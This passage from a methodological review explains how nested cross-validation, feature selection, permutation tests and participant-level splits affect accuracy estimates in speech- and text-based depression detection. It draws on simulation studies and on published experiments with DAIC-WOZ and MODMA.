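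Fitting the scaling, vocabulary or topic model on all participants usually inflates the score only a little, because these steps don't normally use the labels. Steps that do use the labels can inflate it greatly, as in Ambroise and McLachlan's experiment with shuffled labels.

Oversampling before dividing the data can be almost as bad. Suppose 30 of the 100 participants are depressed and the team copies their records until there are 70. Most of the depressed cases in a test fold will then have an exact copy in the training set, and the model only has to recognise them. The team should oversample only within each training portion and leave the test fold with its real mix of people.

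Early stopping and setting the decision threshold both require predictions for people the model did not train on. The inner loop provides these, so the team does not need to take them from the test fold. By step 5, the winning candidate has one prediction for each of the 80 people in the outer training set, each from a model that did not train on that person. The team can set the threshold on those 80 predictions and apply it unchanged to the 20 people in the test fold. For early stopping, the team can use the number of training rounds that worked best in the inner folds.

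Changing the wording of a large language model's prompt doesn't train anything, so a team can compare wordings fixed in advance without inner folds. With 20 wordings and 100 participants, it can run every wording on every participant once, which takes 2,000 queries, and store the answers. For each outer fold, it then picks the wording that did best on the 80 training participants and scores it on the other 20. If the prompt contains example cases, though, these have to come from the training portion, and the team has to run the queries again for each fold.

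Selecting a prompt wording within each fold only works if the list of wordings existed before anyone saw how they performed. A researcher who reads the model's mistakes on all 100 people and then rewrites the prompt has used the test participants to develop it, and repeating the selection in each fold can't undo this. The same problem arises when someone invents a feature after looking through all the transcripts. Researchers can avoid it by developing prompts and features on people who will never be in a test fold.

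### Which steps can stay outside

A team can safely run all the texts through a frozen encoder, one whose weights stay unchanged, before splitting the data, provided the encoder's original training data did not include the study's participants. A person's embedding depends only on that person's text and the frozen weights, so computing it inside the loop would give the same numbers. Gu and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a language model trained on text from Wikipedia and books.

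They also used only the second-to-last of its 24 layers, because earlier research had found that this layer works well for this kind of task. That decision could stay outside the inner loop too. If they had tried all 24 layers on their own participants and kept the best, the comparison would have belonged inside the loop.

Features that a fixed formula computes from one person's recording, such as speaking rate or average pause length, are harmless for the same reason. The team can compute a feature once at the start if removing one participant from the dataset would not change anyone else's value, and if nobody chose the feature by its score.

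Some steps fail this test but probably do little harm. Before cross-validation, Krstajic and colleagues removed features that hardly varied between compounds or that duplicated a combination of others. In one dataset, this cut 5,401 features to 379. They consider it acceptable because it ignores the labels, but acknowledge that not everyone agrees. A cautious team can instead repeat such a filter within every training portion, which takes little computing time.

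### Nesting in the "text" package

Many psychologists run nested cross-validation with existing software instead of programming it themselves. In *The Text-Package*, Kjell, Giorgi and Schwartz (2023) introduced "text", a package for the statistical language R that converts written answers into embeddings and trains models on them. They chose default settings that researchers with no experience of language models could use unchanged. The package reached version 1.9 in June 2026 (Kjell, Giorgi and Schwartz, 2026, *Package ‘text’*).

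The source code for one release shows how its main training function, *textTrainRegression*, does the nesting. By default, the function fits ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty that shrinks its weights, and makes ten outer folds. Within each outer training set, it uses a single split instead of full inner cross-validation, training on three quarters of the people and comparing 33 penalties on the remaining quarter. With 600 participants, this means training on 405 people and comparing penalties on 135, then retraining on all 540 and predicting for the 60 in the test fold. The whole estimate takes 10 × (33 + 1) = 340 fits, compared with 3,310 for a ten-fold inner loop.

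The function recalculates the scaling in every training portion, along with imputation and principal component analysis (which condenses the embeddings into fewer numbers) if the user asks for them. It pools the predictions from the ten test folds and reports their correlation with the true values. It also saves the penalty selected in each fold, so users can check for the kind of disagreement described above.

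To build the final model, the function takes the penalty chosen most often across the ten folds and trains once on everyone's data, instead of repeating the search. The outer score therefore evaluates a slightly different procedure from the one that produced the final model. The difference is likely to be small because there is only one penalty to choose, and the most common of ten choices is probably more reliable than any single one.

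Users can switch to inner cross-validation, but in this release the code judges each penalty by its lowest error in any single inner fold, rather than its average error across the folds. The code may therefore choose a penalty just because it did best on the easiest group of people. This makes the choice noisier, but it does not make the outer score too high. The mistake happens entirely within the training portion, so any harm it does to the model lowers the outer score too.

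The function splits a table by row and has no setting for keeping one person's rows together. Researchers with more than one text per person need to combine each person's texts into one row first.

### Common mistakes

The outer loop produces one model per fold. Keeping the one with the highest score is unlikely to yield a better model, because its test fold probably just had people who were easier to classify. If the procedure's true accuracy is 70% and each of five test folds has 20 people, the best fold will score about 82% on average by chance.

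Researchers can also lose the benefit of nesting if they take the settings selected most often across the outer folds and report the score from a flat cross-validation that uses those settings on the same people. Data from all the participants helped to choose the settings, just as when flat cross-validation is used from the start. Repeating the nested procedure with different random splits is good practice if the team reports the average score, but not if it reports the best one.

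The hardest mistake to spot is running nested cross-validation separately for several algorithms or sets of features and reporting the highest score. That score has selection bias, as the highest of any set of scores does. The solution is to run nested cross-validation once, with all the options in one list of candidates, which requires no more model fits. With five outer folds, five inner folds, and three algorithms with 20 settings each, three separate runs take 3 × 505 = 1,515 fits, while one run with 60 candidates takes 5 × (5 × 60 + 1) = 1,505.

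A team that wants to choose between models by hand can keep a separate group of people for a final test. Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026) did this with the "text" package in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*. They asked people open questions about their mental health, converted the answers into embeddings with a frozen encoder and trained ridge regression with ten-fold nested cross-validation. The model predicted how much support each person needed on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (potential crisis). For the 600 people in the development set, the ratings to predict came mainly from psychology graduate students who had read the answers.

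The researchers used the nested loop only to choose the penalty, and chose the questions themselves by comparing nested scores. They started with a general question about mental health, which gave a correlation of 0.79, and then tried adding each of the seven other questions. The one on suicidal thoughts helped most, raising the correlation to 0.84. Adding medical history raised it to 0.86, and adding a list of words about depression raised it to 0.87. They also compared nested scores to decide how to prepare the text, and found that putting the question in front of each answer helped. The 0.87 therefore came from repeatedly picking the option with the best nested score, and the last addition only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

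The team then preregistered the model and tested it on 212 other people. Its correlation with student ratings was again 0.87. The correlation for the simpler model with only the general question fell from 0.79 to 0.76, even though the team had not picked that question by its score. Differences of this size can therefore easily be chance. Selection bias was probably small here because there were 600 people, the options overlapped heavily, and some of the questions clearly added information.

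Wiebel and colleagues' main result is a lower correlation, 0.82, between the model's ratings and the average rating of two or three experienced psychotherapists. The psychotherapists had also seen questionnaire scores, clinical history and several weeks of further answers. Selection bias doesn't explain the lower correlation. The students' own ratings also correlated with the psychotherapists' at 0.82.

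## How far apart are the schemes when the true answer is known?

Few teams can recruit a couple of hundred new people to check a score, as Wiebel and colleagues did. Researchers who simulate their data can generate unlimited simulated people, and they know the true answer. The simplest simulations use null data, in which the features carry no information about the label. With two classes of equal size, every model then has a true accuracy of 50%, and a scheme whose scores average above 50% is optimistic.

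Three studies have compared schemes when the true answer is known. Varma and Simon simulated gene activity data, Vabalas and colleagues aimed their study at autism research, and Ghasemzadeh and colleagues work on voice disorders. None of them simulated the speech or writing of people with mental health conditions, but their samples are similarly small.

### Tuning one or two settings on 40 samples

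Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets for each test, with 20 samples in each of two classes and 6,000 features. On each dataset they tuned a classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error. They then trained the classifier on all 40 samples, using the settings that gave that error, and measured its true error on 20,000 new samples.

They tested two classifiers. Shrunken centroids assigns a sample to the class with the nearer average profile, and its one setting controls how strongly it discounts small differences between the classes. The support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The SVM had two settings and used three features, which were chosen again in each round without the held-out sample, so any inflation comes from tuning alone.

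| Scheme and classifier | Data | Average estimated error | Average true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, shrunken centroids | Null | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Flat, SVM | Null | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Nested, shrunken centroids | Null | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Nested, SVM | Ten informative features | 35.3% | 32.0% |

With flat cross-validation, the estimated error for shrunken centroids was below 30% on 18.5% of the null datasets. For the SVM, the paper's abstract gives this figure as 38%, but its results table gives 22.2%. The lower figure is more plausible because the same table shows a bias of more than 20 points on 25.3% of datasets. When the true error is 50%, a bias that large is nearly equivalent to an estimate below 30%.

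The standard error of an accuracy measured on 40 samples is about 7.9 points. By the best-of-several calculation used earlier, choosing the best of about ten independent useless models would produce a bias of 12.2 points, and choosing the best of about four would produce 8.3. The SVM search covered many more than four combinations of settings, but neighbouring settings make similar predictions, so they are not independent.

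Nested cross-validation removed the optimism but left some pessimism. This pessimism more likely came from the outer loop than from training on 39 samples instead of 40, which is Varma and Simon's explanation, because an extra sample can't help on null data. The outer loop left out one sample at a time, so that sample's class was always in the minority in the training set. This is a milder form of the problem that defeats the majority-class rule described earlier. Austin, Pe'er and Korem measured the effect on random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024). Under leave-one-out, penalised logistic regression averaged 0.23 and random forests averaged 0.48.

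The same pessimism probably hides part of the SVM's selection bias, since Varma and Simon tuned it by leave-one-out as well. They note that the two biases add up, so a flat score can look about right because the two happen to offset each other.

### Is it worse to select features or to tune on everyone's data?

Vabalas and colleagues varied the sample size from 20 to 1,000 and separated feature selection from tuning. They generated 50 useless features and ran each analysis 50 times at each sample size. The simpler of their two algorithms kept the ten features that differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression. The more complex one discarded features one by one and fitted an SVM.

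| Scheme | Data used to select features | Data used to tune | Accuracy on null data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train/test split | Training part | Training part | About 50% at all sizes |
| Nested 10-fold | Training part | Training part | About 50% at all sizes |
| Partly nested, tuning on everyone | Training part | Everyone | Significantly above 50% at 56% of sizes with the SVM, 2% with logistic regression |
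| Partly nested, selection on everyone | Everyone | Training part | Significantly above 50% at all sizes |
| "K-fold" | Everyone | Everyone | Well above 50% in small samples, and still above it with 1,000 people |

Selecting features on everyone's data did far more harm than tuning on it. Vabalas and colleagues warn that this depends on the study, because their algorithms relied heavily on selection, which cut 50 features to ten. Tuning could matter more where selection matters less. Varma and Simon's results support that caution, since tuning alone biased their estimates by 8 to 12 points with 40 samples.

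The bias persists at 1,000 people because chance differences shrink only with the square root of the sample size. A rough calculation, for a team that picks the ten best of its useless, independent features on everyone and then runs 10-fold cross-validation, gives these average accuracies:

| People | Best 10 of 50 features | Best 10 of 6,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 69% | 90% |
| 200 | 61% | 76% |
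| 1,000 | 55% | 62% |

Many speech studies extract hundreds or thousands of features, so they probably risk more bias than the results with 50 features show. When Vabalas and colleagues held the sample at 100 people and raised the number of features from 20 to 200, the bias grew for both algorithms. A larger grid of settings increased the bias for the SVM but not for logistic regression.

Combrisson and Jerbi had earlier found that cross-validated accuracy on noise exceeded 50% in small samples, and suggested that this happens because small samples approximate randomness badly. Vabalas and colleagues dispute this explanation because nested cross-validation and the train/test split stayed at 50% with equally small samples.

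A further test used data in which ten of the 50 features were informative, each shifted by half a standard deviation in one class. The best possible rule for such data is right about 78.5% of the time. Nested and train/test scores rose with the sample size and levelled off near 77% at about 700 people. K-fold scores were higher throughout, and with fewer than 60 people they often reached 100%, which no model could achieve on new people. The gap between K-fold and nested scores was smaller than on null data, as expected when some features help.

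### The survey of 55 autism studies

If flawed validation is common, published accuracies should be highest in the smallest studies. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants. The correlation between the logarithm of the sample size and the reported accuracy was −0.70, so sample size accounted for 49% of the variance in accuracy. The correlation was −0.64 among the brain imaging studies, which made up most of the survey, and −0.90 among nine studies using other kinds of data. It was −0.61 among five motion-tracking studies, which were too few for the result to be statistically significant.

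Larger samples should make models better, so a strong negative correlation between sample size and accuracy needs explaining. Selection bias would produce it, and the simulations show that the effect is large enough. Publication bias would also produce it. Scores vary more in small studies, and if only the high ones are published, accuracy will fall with sample size even when every team validated correctly. Neither the survey nor the similar trend in published speech studies can distinguish between the two explanations.

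### What 50 pairs can score by chance

Ghasemzadeh and colleagues looked at the whole range of scores that useless features can produce. They generated 20 features for equal numbers of patients and controls and used forward selection to choose two, adding whichever feature improved accuracy most. They repeated each simulation 5,000 times with logistic regression under four schemes:

- Single holdout: train on 70% of the people and keep the features that score best on the other 30%.
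- 10-fold: keep the features with the best average score across the ten test folds (flat cross-validation, in the terms used here).
- Train-validation-test: set aside 15% of the people, select features by 10-fold cross-validation on the rest, and test once.
- Nested 10-fold.

On null data, the first two schemes were optimistic, and more so with more features, while the other two averaged about 50% accuracy. With 50 pairs, or 100 people, useless features reached an accuracy of at least 76.7% in one run out of 20 under the single holdout, compared with at least 62% under nested 10-fold cross-validation.

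The holdout figure of 76.7%, which is 23 right answers from 30 test participants, is easy to reproduce approximately. A single useless model reaches 65% about one time in 20, and the best of 20 independent useless models reaches about 76% equally often. Choosing the best-scoring model on a small test set is enough to make noise look like a useful classifier.

A study of fifty pairs is not especially small. *Automated analysis of speech as a marker of sub-clinical psychotic experiences* reports that earlier studies of speech and psychosis had fewer than 50 participants per group and that most used more than ten features.

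### Two meanings of holdout

Vabalas and colleagues found that their train/test split was unbiased, while Ghasemzadeh and colleagues found that their single holdout was the most biased scheme they tested. The results differ because only Ghasemzadeh and colleagues used the test set to choose features, though both schemes can be called "holdout", as noted earlier. The train-validation-test scheme in Ghasemzadeh and colleagues, which corresponds to the train/test split in Vabalas and colleagues, was also unbiased.

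Ghasemzadeh and colleagues nevertheless advise against train-validation-test because its scores vary so much. Their test set held only 15 of 100 people, so each person's result changed the accuracy by almost seven points. Their objection is much weaker when the test set is large.

### How many people it takes to detect a real difference

A scheme with widely scattered scores needs more people to show that a model beats chance. In a second set of simulations, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues made some features informative and looked for the smallest sample that would give a result significant at the 5% level 80% of the time. They measured each feature's strength by Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. When two of the 20 features were informative, each with d = 0.6, nested 10-fold cross-validation needed about 100 pairs and train-validation-test needed at least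 200.

Even with perfect knowledge of both features, the best rule for this problem is right only 66% of the time. With 200 pairs, a 15% test set holds 60 people, and useless features would score 61% or more on it about one time in 20, only five points below the best rule. Nested cross-validation tests everyone, so their scores would stay closer to 50% and a smaller sample is enough.

Ghasemzadeh and colleagues fitted a formula to the requirement for nested 10-fold. For two informative features among 20, it comes to roughly:

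pairs needed ≈ 31 / d² + 2

| Strength of each feature (d) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 199 |
| 0.6 | 89 |
| 0.8 | 51 |
| 1.0 | 33 |

Halving the strength of the features roughly quadruples the required sample size. The formula assumes that the two features are equally strong and unrelated, so its result is only a starting point for a real study.

According to the paper's abstract, nested cross-validation had the highest power (the chance of detecting a real effect), but in its results flat 10-fold cross-validation had slightly more. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues think this is because the flat version selects features using all the data, while each outer round of the nested version uses 90%. A biased scheme can have high power here because they compared each scheme's scores with the scores it produced on null data. If scores under flat cross-validation average 60% with useless features,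 a score has to be well above 60% to count as evidence of a real effect.

Flat cross-validation can therefore be used to test whether the features contain any signal, provided the comparison accounts for the search, but its accuracy estimate is still wrong. With real data, researchers can make the comparison with a permutation test, in which they shuffle the labels many times and repeat the entire analysis each time.

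The test can give too many false positives if the shuffled runs don't repeat the search for the best pipeline. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated null data from 40 people and chose among one, four or eight analysis pipelines. When the shuffled runs used only the winning pipeline, the false positive rates were 7%, 10% and 24%, respectively. When the shuffled runs repeated the choice, the rates were 7%, 3% and 4%. Each rate is imprecise because it comes from only 25 to 30 simulated studies, but the first set rises with the number of pipelines, as expected in theory.

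### Selecting the right features takes more people

A team may care less about accuracy than about which features matter, for instance whether depression shows in pauses or in pitch. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues counted how often each scheme selected the two truly informative features. With d = 0.8 and 100 pairs, the single holdout selected both about 20% of the time, and nested 10-fold cross-validation did so about 80% of the time.

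Nesting accounts for little of that difference. Flat 10-fold cross-validation did almost as well as nested, and Ghasemzadeh and colleagues attribute nesting's small advantage to the final vote among the ten outer folds. Averaging over ten test folds before choosing a feature, instead of using only one, helps most.

Finding the right features takes a much larger sample than beating chance, so a study can correctly conclude that speech differs between two groups but select the wrong features. At d = 0.6 with 20 features, 89 pairs are enough for a significant result, but both selected features will be correct only half the time. Raising that to 80% takes 169 pairs, and 95% takes 247.

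### The same comparison on real voice recordings

Nobody knows the true accuracy for real data, but whether scores rise or fall as the sample grows is informative. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues reused the recordings of women with and without a voice disorder that they had used to study the stability of feature selection. They drew random subsets of 25 to 125 pairs, selected four of the 48 features, and repeated this 500 times at each size.

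Scores from the single holdout and flat 10-fold fell as the sample grew, while scores from train-validation-test and nested 10-fold rose. More training data should improve a model or leave it about as good, so the falling scores suggest an optimistic bias that shrinks as the sample grows. Rising scores are what we would expect from a scheme without this bias.

Publication bias might explain the decline in the autism survey, but it can't explain this one, because all the subsets came from one dataset and the researchers reported the average over every draw. Validation that reuses the test data is enough to make accuracy fall as sample size grows.

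### What independent, bell-curve features leave out

In all three studies, the simulated features were normally distributed and unrelated to each other, and each person or sample contributed one record. Real speech and text data differ from this in ways that could raise or lower the numbers.

Real features are often correlated, including different measures of loudness and many dimensions of an embedding. This correlation should reduce selection bias, as explained earlier. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, tested whether it removes the problem, using 32 real datasets of highly correlated features computed from medical scans. One dataset had about 60 features per patient. Demircioğlu estimated performance on half of each dataset under several schemes and checked the estimates against the other half. Flat k-fold overestimated AUC by up to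 0.128. A holdout kept out of model selection was nearly unbiased, and nested cross-validation was off by small amounts in either direction. Flat cross-validation can therefore be too optimistic even when features are highly correlated, though this study tested scans rather than speech.

Speech data also tend to have many records per person. Alve simulated 8 to 30 closely similar records for each participant. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, 40 such participants supply about 760 records but only the equivalent of about 53 independent observations. Alve used nested cross-validation and kept all of a person's records on the same side of every split, and the average AUC on null data was close to 0.5, the correct value. Even though the AUC was unbiased, a significance test that treated every record as independent found an effect in 70 to 80% of the null datasets. A permutation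 test that shuffled labels between participants did so in 2.5 to 10%.

Real data are also distributed differently from simulated data. Word counts are mostly zeros with a few large values, recordings contain outliers, and groups are often unequal in size. Ghasemzadeh and colleagues listed several of these simplifications as limitations and checked two of them. When one group was up to twice the size of the other, their sample size formula was off by 12% on average. In the worst case they describe, which combined weak features with the largest imbalance, it was off by 71%.

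Shuffling the labels of a real dataset avoids most of these assumptions, because the resulting null data keep the features' real distributions and correlations. *Entropy-Dominated Temporal Vocal Dynamics as Digital Biomarkers for Depression Detection (2026)* reports 1,000 shuffles for 142 people, 42 of them depressed. The AUC averaged 0.496, so the analysis steps repeated in each shuffle did not inflate it. But the standard deviation was 0.072, about a third more than the textbook value of 0.053 for useless predictions that are independent of each other. With that larger spread, useless features would reach an AUC of about 0.61 one time in 20. The real labels gave 0.646, which is significant (p = 0.017) but not far above 0.61.

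When labels are shuffled, all of a speaker's recordings must get the same label. *Evaluating pretrained speech embedding systems for dysarthria detection across heterogenous datasets (2025)*, a study of a motor speech disorder, did this. It then used a t-test to compare 20 runs of 5-fold cross-validation with the real labels against 20 with shuffled ones. This is a weaker check than a full permutation test. Repeated runs on the same speakers vary less than runs on fresh samples would, so a t-test that treats them as independent will produce significant results too easily.

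### Bias and spread by scheme

A scheme's bias depends on whether the test data influenced any choice, while the spread of its estimates depends mainly on how many people it tests and how many splits it averages. *Crossing the Validation Crisis (2026)* found that averaging 20 random splits of real data could improve precision as much as making the test set up to about 11 times larger. Averaging does not reduce selection bias. Baygin and colleagues add that the scatter between repeated splits doesn't show how much a score would change with a new sample of people.

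In the table, single-holdout scores varied less on null data than nested cross-validation scores. This is a side effect of keeping only the best score, because the highest of 20 independent scores varies about half as much as any one of them. On the real voice recordings, where the researchers redrew the split 500 times, holdout scores varied widely.

| Scheme | Bias | Spread | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
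| Holdout, features chosen on the test set | Strongly optimistic, more so with more features | Deceptively narrow on null data, wide on real data | Useless features reach 76.7% in one run out of 20 with 50 pairs |
| k-fold after selecting features on everyone | Strongly optimistic | With some informative features, widest at about 60 people; narrower in smaller samples, where many scores reach 100% | Still above 50% on null data with 1,000 people |
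| Flat k-fold | Optimistic, less so with more people or fewer choices | Narrowest | Tuning one setting on 40 null samples gives 62% on average |
| Leave-one-out, nothing selected | Pessimistic for models that lean towards the larger class | Can be wide | Logistic regression averages an AUC of 0.23 on random data |
| Train-validation-test, test set used once | Close to none | Widest, because few people are in the test set | At least 200 pairs needed to detect two features with d = 0.6 |
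| Nested k-fold | Close to none | Between flat k-fold and train-validation-test | About 100 pairs needed for the same two features |

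## What happens when the same person appears in training and test data?

Nested cross-validation gives a fair score for new people only if nobody in a test fold also appears in the data used to train the model. If a team splits recordings or posts at random rather than by person, the same person can end up in both sets. A model can then score well by recognising a voice or writing style and repeating the label it had in training. Auditors have found this error, called speaker overlap, in many published depression studies.

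### How a model can recall a label

Voices differ in pitch, accent and resonance, recordings differ in microphone and room, and writers differ in their favourite words, spelling and punctuation. These differences may have nothing to do with depression, but in most datasets all of a person's recordings or posts have the same label. If 19 of a woman's 20 recordings are in the training data under the label "depressed", a model can classify the twentieth correctly because it resembles the other 19.

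Nested cross-validation does not prevent inflated scores when the same person appears in training and test data. Suppose a team records 60 people 20 times each, decides who counts as "depressed" by tossing a coin, and has features that tell the 60 voices apart perfectly. No model can predict a coin toss for a new person, so the true accuracy on new people is 50%. But if the team assigns the 1,200 recordings to folds at random, nested cross-validation will give an accuracy of nearly 100%. The inner loop picks the candidate model that recognises voices best, and the outer loop tests it on other recordings of the same voices. No test recording influenced the choice of model, so there is no selection bias. The score correctly estimates how well the model labels further recordings of these 60 people, but the team already knows their labels.

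When the same people appear in training and test data, a team can check whether the model is recognising them by running a permutation test that shuffles labels between people. If accuracy on the shuffled labels stays well above chance, the model is recognising people.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, give a small example with Parkinson's disease. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model that uses walking speed correctly classifies only about half of new people like these. If each person has ten records and the records are split at random, the model can learn that anyone walking at exactly 0.4 is healthy, and its test accuracy is 100%.

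They also ran a simulation in which the true answer was known. Leaving out a small term that all people share, each simulated feature was:

feature = a × disease + b × personal difference + c × variation between records

Disease is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, and the personal difference is the same in all of a person's records. With few people, raising b greatly increased the error under a participant-level split but not under a random split of records. Saeb and colleagues then tested the trained models on ten more simulated people. The true error was close to the participant-level estimate, while the random split had greatly underestimated it. The gap narrowed as the number of people rose from 4 to 32, because people are harder to tell apart in a larger group, but it did not disappear.

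Overlap can inflate a score even when a person's label changes. On real phone-sensor data from people sitting, walking and climbing stairs, Saeb and colleagues found an error of about 2% with a random split, even with only two people. With a participant-level split, the error was 27% with two people and about 7% with 30. When the same person is in both sets, a model can learn how that person walks and recognize it in the test data, even though it can't recall one fixed label per person.

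### Keeping people together in both loops

A participant-level split prevents this, but the team has to use one in both loops, for different reasons.

| Outer folds divide | Inner folds divide | Effect on the selected model | Effect on the score for new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Suits new people | Close to unbiased |
| People | Recordings | May depend on recognising people | Fair, but probably lower than it could have been |
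| Recordings | People | Suits new people | Too high |
| Recordings | Recordings | May depend on recognising people | Too high |

If a dataset has 100 people with 20 recordings each, and there are five outer folds, each test fold contains 20 people and all 400 of their recordings. The inner loop should then divide the other 80 people into groups of 16. If it divides their 1,600 recordings at random instead, it will favour candidates that are good at recognising voices, such as a flexible model with a weak penalty. The outer score will still be fair, because the 20 test people are new, but the team may end up with a worse model.

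This second mistake, letting the inner folds separate recordings from the same person, is easy to make and hard for readers to detect. *Audio Frequency-Time Dual Domain Evaluation on Depression Diagnosis* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used MODMA, a Mandarin dataset with 29 recordings from each of 52 people. The researchers put 42 people in the training set and 10 in the test set, explaining that a model could otherwise memorise individual voices. They also tuned models by grid search with cross-validation, but do not mention whether those folds kept each person's recordings together. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, a grid search given only a number of folds splits the data by row, even if the researcher split the outer loop by person.

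The library has two tools that prevent this. GroupKFold takes an identifier for each row and keeps rows with the same identifier in the same fold. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) used it because one user's posts share a writing style, a vocabulary and a risk status. StratifiedGroupKFold also tries to keep the proportion of depressed people similar in every fold, which matters when a fold has only ten or twenty people. Data held out for early stopping or setting a decision threshold should also come from separate people.

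Authors don't always fully explain how they divided the data. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (2026), a review, describes two studies that pooled the days of data from all participants and assigned them to folds at random. A third study left out all of one participant's data at a time, and a fourth used k-fold cross-validation without reporting whether it kept each participant's data in a single fold.

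### The same 714 test segments, with and without overlap

Comparing a random split with a participant-level split doesn't isolate the effect of participant overlap, because the test sets usually differ too. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem on DAIC-WOZ by keeping the test set and the amount of training data constant.

The researchers randomly divided the 189 participants into groups of 151 and 38, then split the segments from each of the 38 people into two halves. The first halves, 714 segments in total, were the test set throughout. The training set without overlap contained all 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. For the training set with overlap, the researchers replaced 714 of those segments with the second halves of the 38 people's segments, keeping the total at 5,117.

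The researchers compared three kinds of model. The first classifies embeddings from Wav2Vec 2.0, a network pretrained on speech. The second combines embeddings from XLS-R, a multilingual version of that network, with a standard set of acoustic features. The third, Wav2Vec-SLS, uses a weighted mixture of all of Wav2Vec's layers. They trained each model with a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder, and with and without adversarial training, which is meant to remove information about the speaker's identity.

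| Model and encoder | Adversarial training | Accuracy without overlap | Accuracy with overlap | Speakers identified (with overlap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec, frozen | No | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| Wav2Vec, frozen | Yes | 57.59% | 75.85% | 93.78% |
| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned | No | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| Wav2Vec, fine-tuned | Yes | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |
| XLS-R plus acoustic, frozen | No | 57.28% | 62.32% | 8.26% |
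| XLS-R plus acoustic, frozen | Yes | 59.38% | 67.09% | 6.16% |
| XLS-R plus acoustic, fine-tuned | No | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |
| XLS-R plus acoustic, fine-tuned | Yes | 54.76% | 54.76% | 10.36% |
| Wav2Vec-SLS, frozen | No | 64.47% | 76.26% | 96.22% |
| Wav2Vec-SLS, frozen | Yes | 55.90% | 79.55% | 89.36% |
| Wav2Vec-SLS, fine-tuned | No | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| Wav2Vec-SLS, fine-tuned | Yes | 66.57% | 96.49% | 88.66% |

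The accuracy of the fine-tuned Wav2Vec model fell from 97.65% to 58.74% when no person appeared in both the training and test data. The test segments and training set size were the same in both cases, so overlap is the only plausible explanation for the 39-point drop.

Even 58.74% is less impressive than it looks. The fine-tuned XLS-R model with adversarial training scored exactly 54.76% with both training sets, and its F1 was 0.7077 both times. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct:

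F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

If a model puts every segment in one class, and a share p of the segments belongs to that class, then its accuracy is p and its F1 for that class is 2p/(1 + p). With p = 0.5476, this gives 0.7077. The model was almost certainly giving the same answer for every segment, and 391 of the 714 test segments must belong to the larger class. (The paper labels the score as macro F1, the average over both classes, but that would be only 0.35 here. Its F1 scores may therefore not be comparable from row to row.)

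The speaker-independent accuracies should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 55%, not 50%. They average 60%, and one is below the baseline. If a model tends to be right or wrong about all of a person's segments, an accuracy from 38 people has a standard error of about 8 points, so most of these models can't be distinguished from one that always gives the same answer. The best accuracy, 70.31%, is about 15 points above the baseline, but it is the highest of 12 scores, so part of that difference may be due to chance.

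Models often give everyone the same label when no speaker appears in both the training and test data. In *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection*, Pattanayak, Chou and colleagues (2026) trained 72 combinations of encoder, method and dataset under this kind of split, and 24 of them gave every speaker the same label. One method averaged an F1 of 0.667 on ten Mandarin speakers, five of them depressed, which is the same score as labeling all ten depressed.

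The speaker-identification results support the explanation that models recall labels by recognising speakers. Guessing among 38 people would be right 2.6% of the time. The XLS-R models identified only 5 to 10% of speakers, and overlap raised their depression accuracy by at most about 8 points. The other models identified 67 to 96% of speakers and gained 12 to 39 points. Identifying speakers was not enough for a near-perfect score, since the frozen Wav2Vec model identified 96% of them but reached only 77% accuracy for depression. Fine-tuning probably helps because it lets the encoder group the embeddings of speakers with the same label.

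Adversarial training did little to solve the problem. It adds a second classifier trained to identify the speaker, and adjusts the encoder to make that classifier fail. In the fine-tuned Wav2Vec model, speaker identification dropped from 91% to 67%, still far above chance, and depression detection accuracy with speaker overlap dropped only from 97.65% to 94.78%. Without overlap, adversarial training raised the accuracy of three models by 2 to 4 points and lowered that of the other three by 4 to 9. Each participant in this dataset has only one label, so anything that identifies the participant also gives the label, and removing all information about identity would also remove the information about depression.

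DAIC-WOZ contains only one interview per person, so when Yeh and colleagues put the same people in the training and test data, both sets of segments came from the same conversation, with the same microphone, background noise and PHQ-8 score. The experiment therefore can't separate recognising a voice from recognising a recording session. Yeh and colleagues call this condition "repeated diagnosis", in which a clinic already has earlier recordings of a patient, but the experiment doesn't show how a model would do when a known patient returns months later in a different state.

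*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in two languages. The experiment used a frozen encoder with logistic regression and relaxed the splitting rules one at a time. Allowing the same speakers in training and test data raised F1 from 0.481 to 0.747 on an extended version of DAIC-WOZ, and from 0.628 to 0.856 on MODMA. Fitting the feature scaling on both training and test speakers changed F1 by less than 0.001. The three-second segments overlapped by half, so a random split could also put some of the same audio in both sets.

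### Posts by the same author

Overlap also occurs in text data, but its effect can be much smaller. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Utsa (2026) trained a logistic regression to distinguish posts in Reddit's anxiety forums from posts in general forums. F1 was about 90% when the same author's posts could appear in both the training and test data, and 89.3% when they could not.

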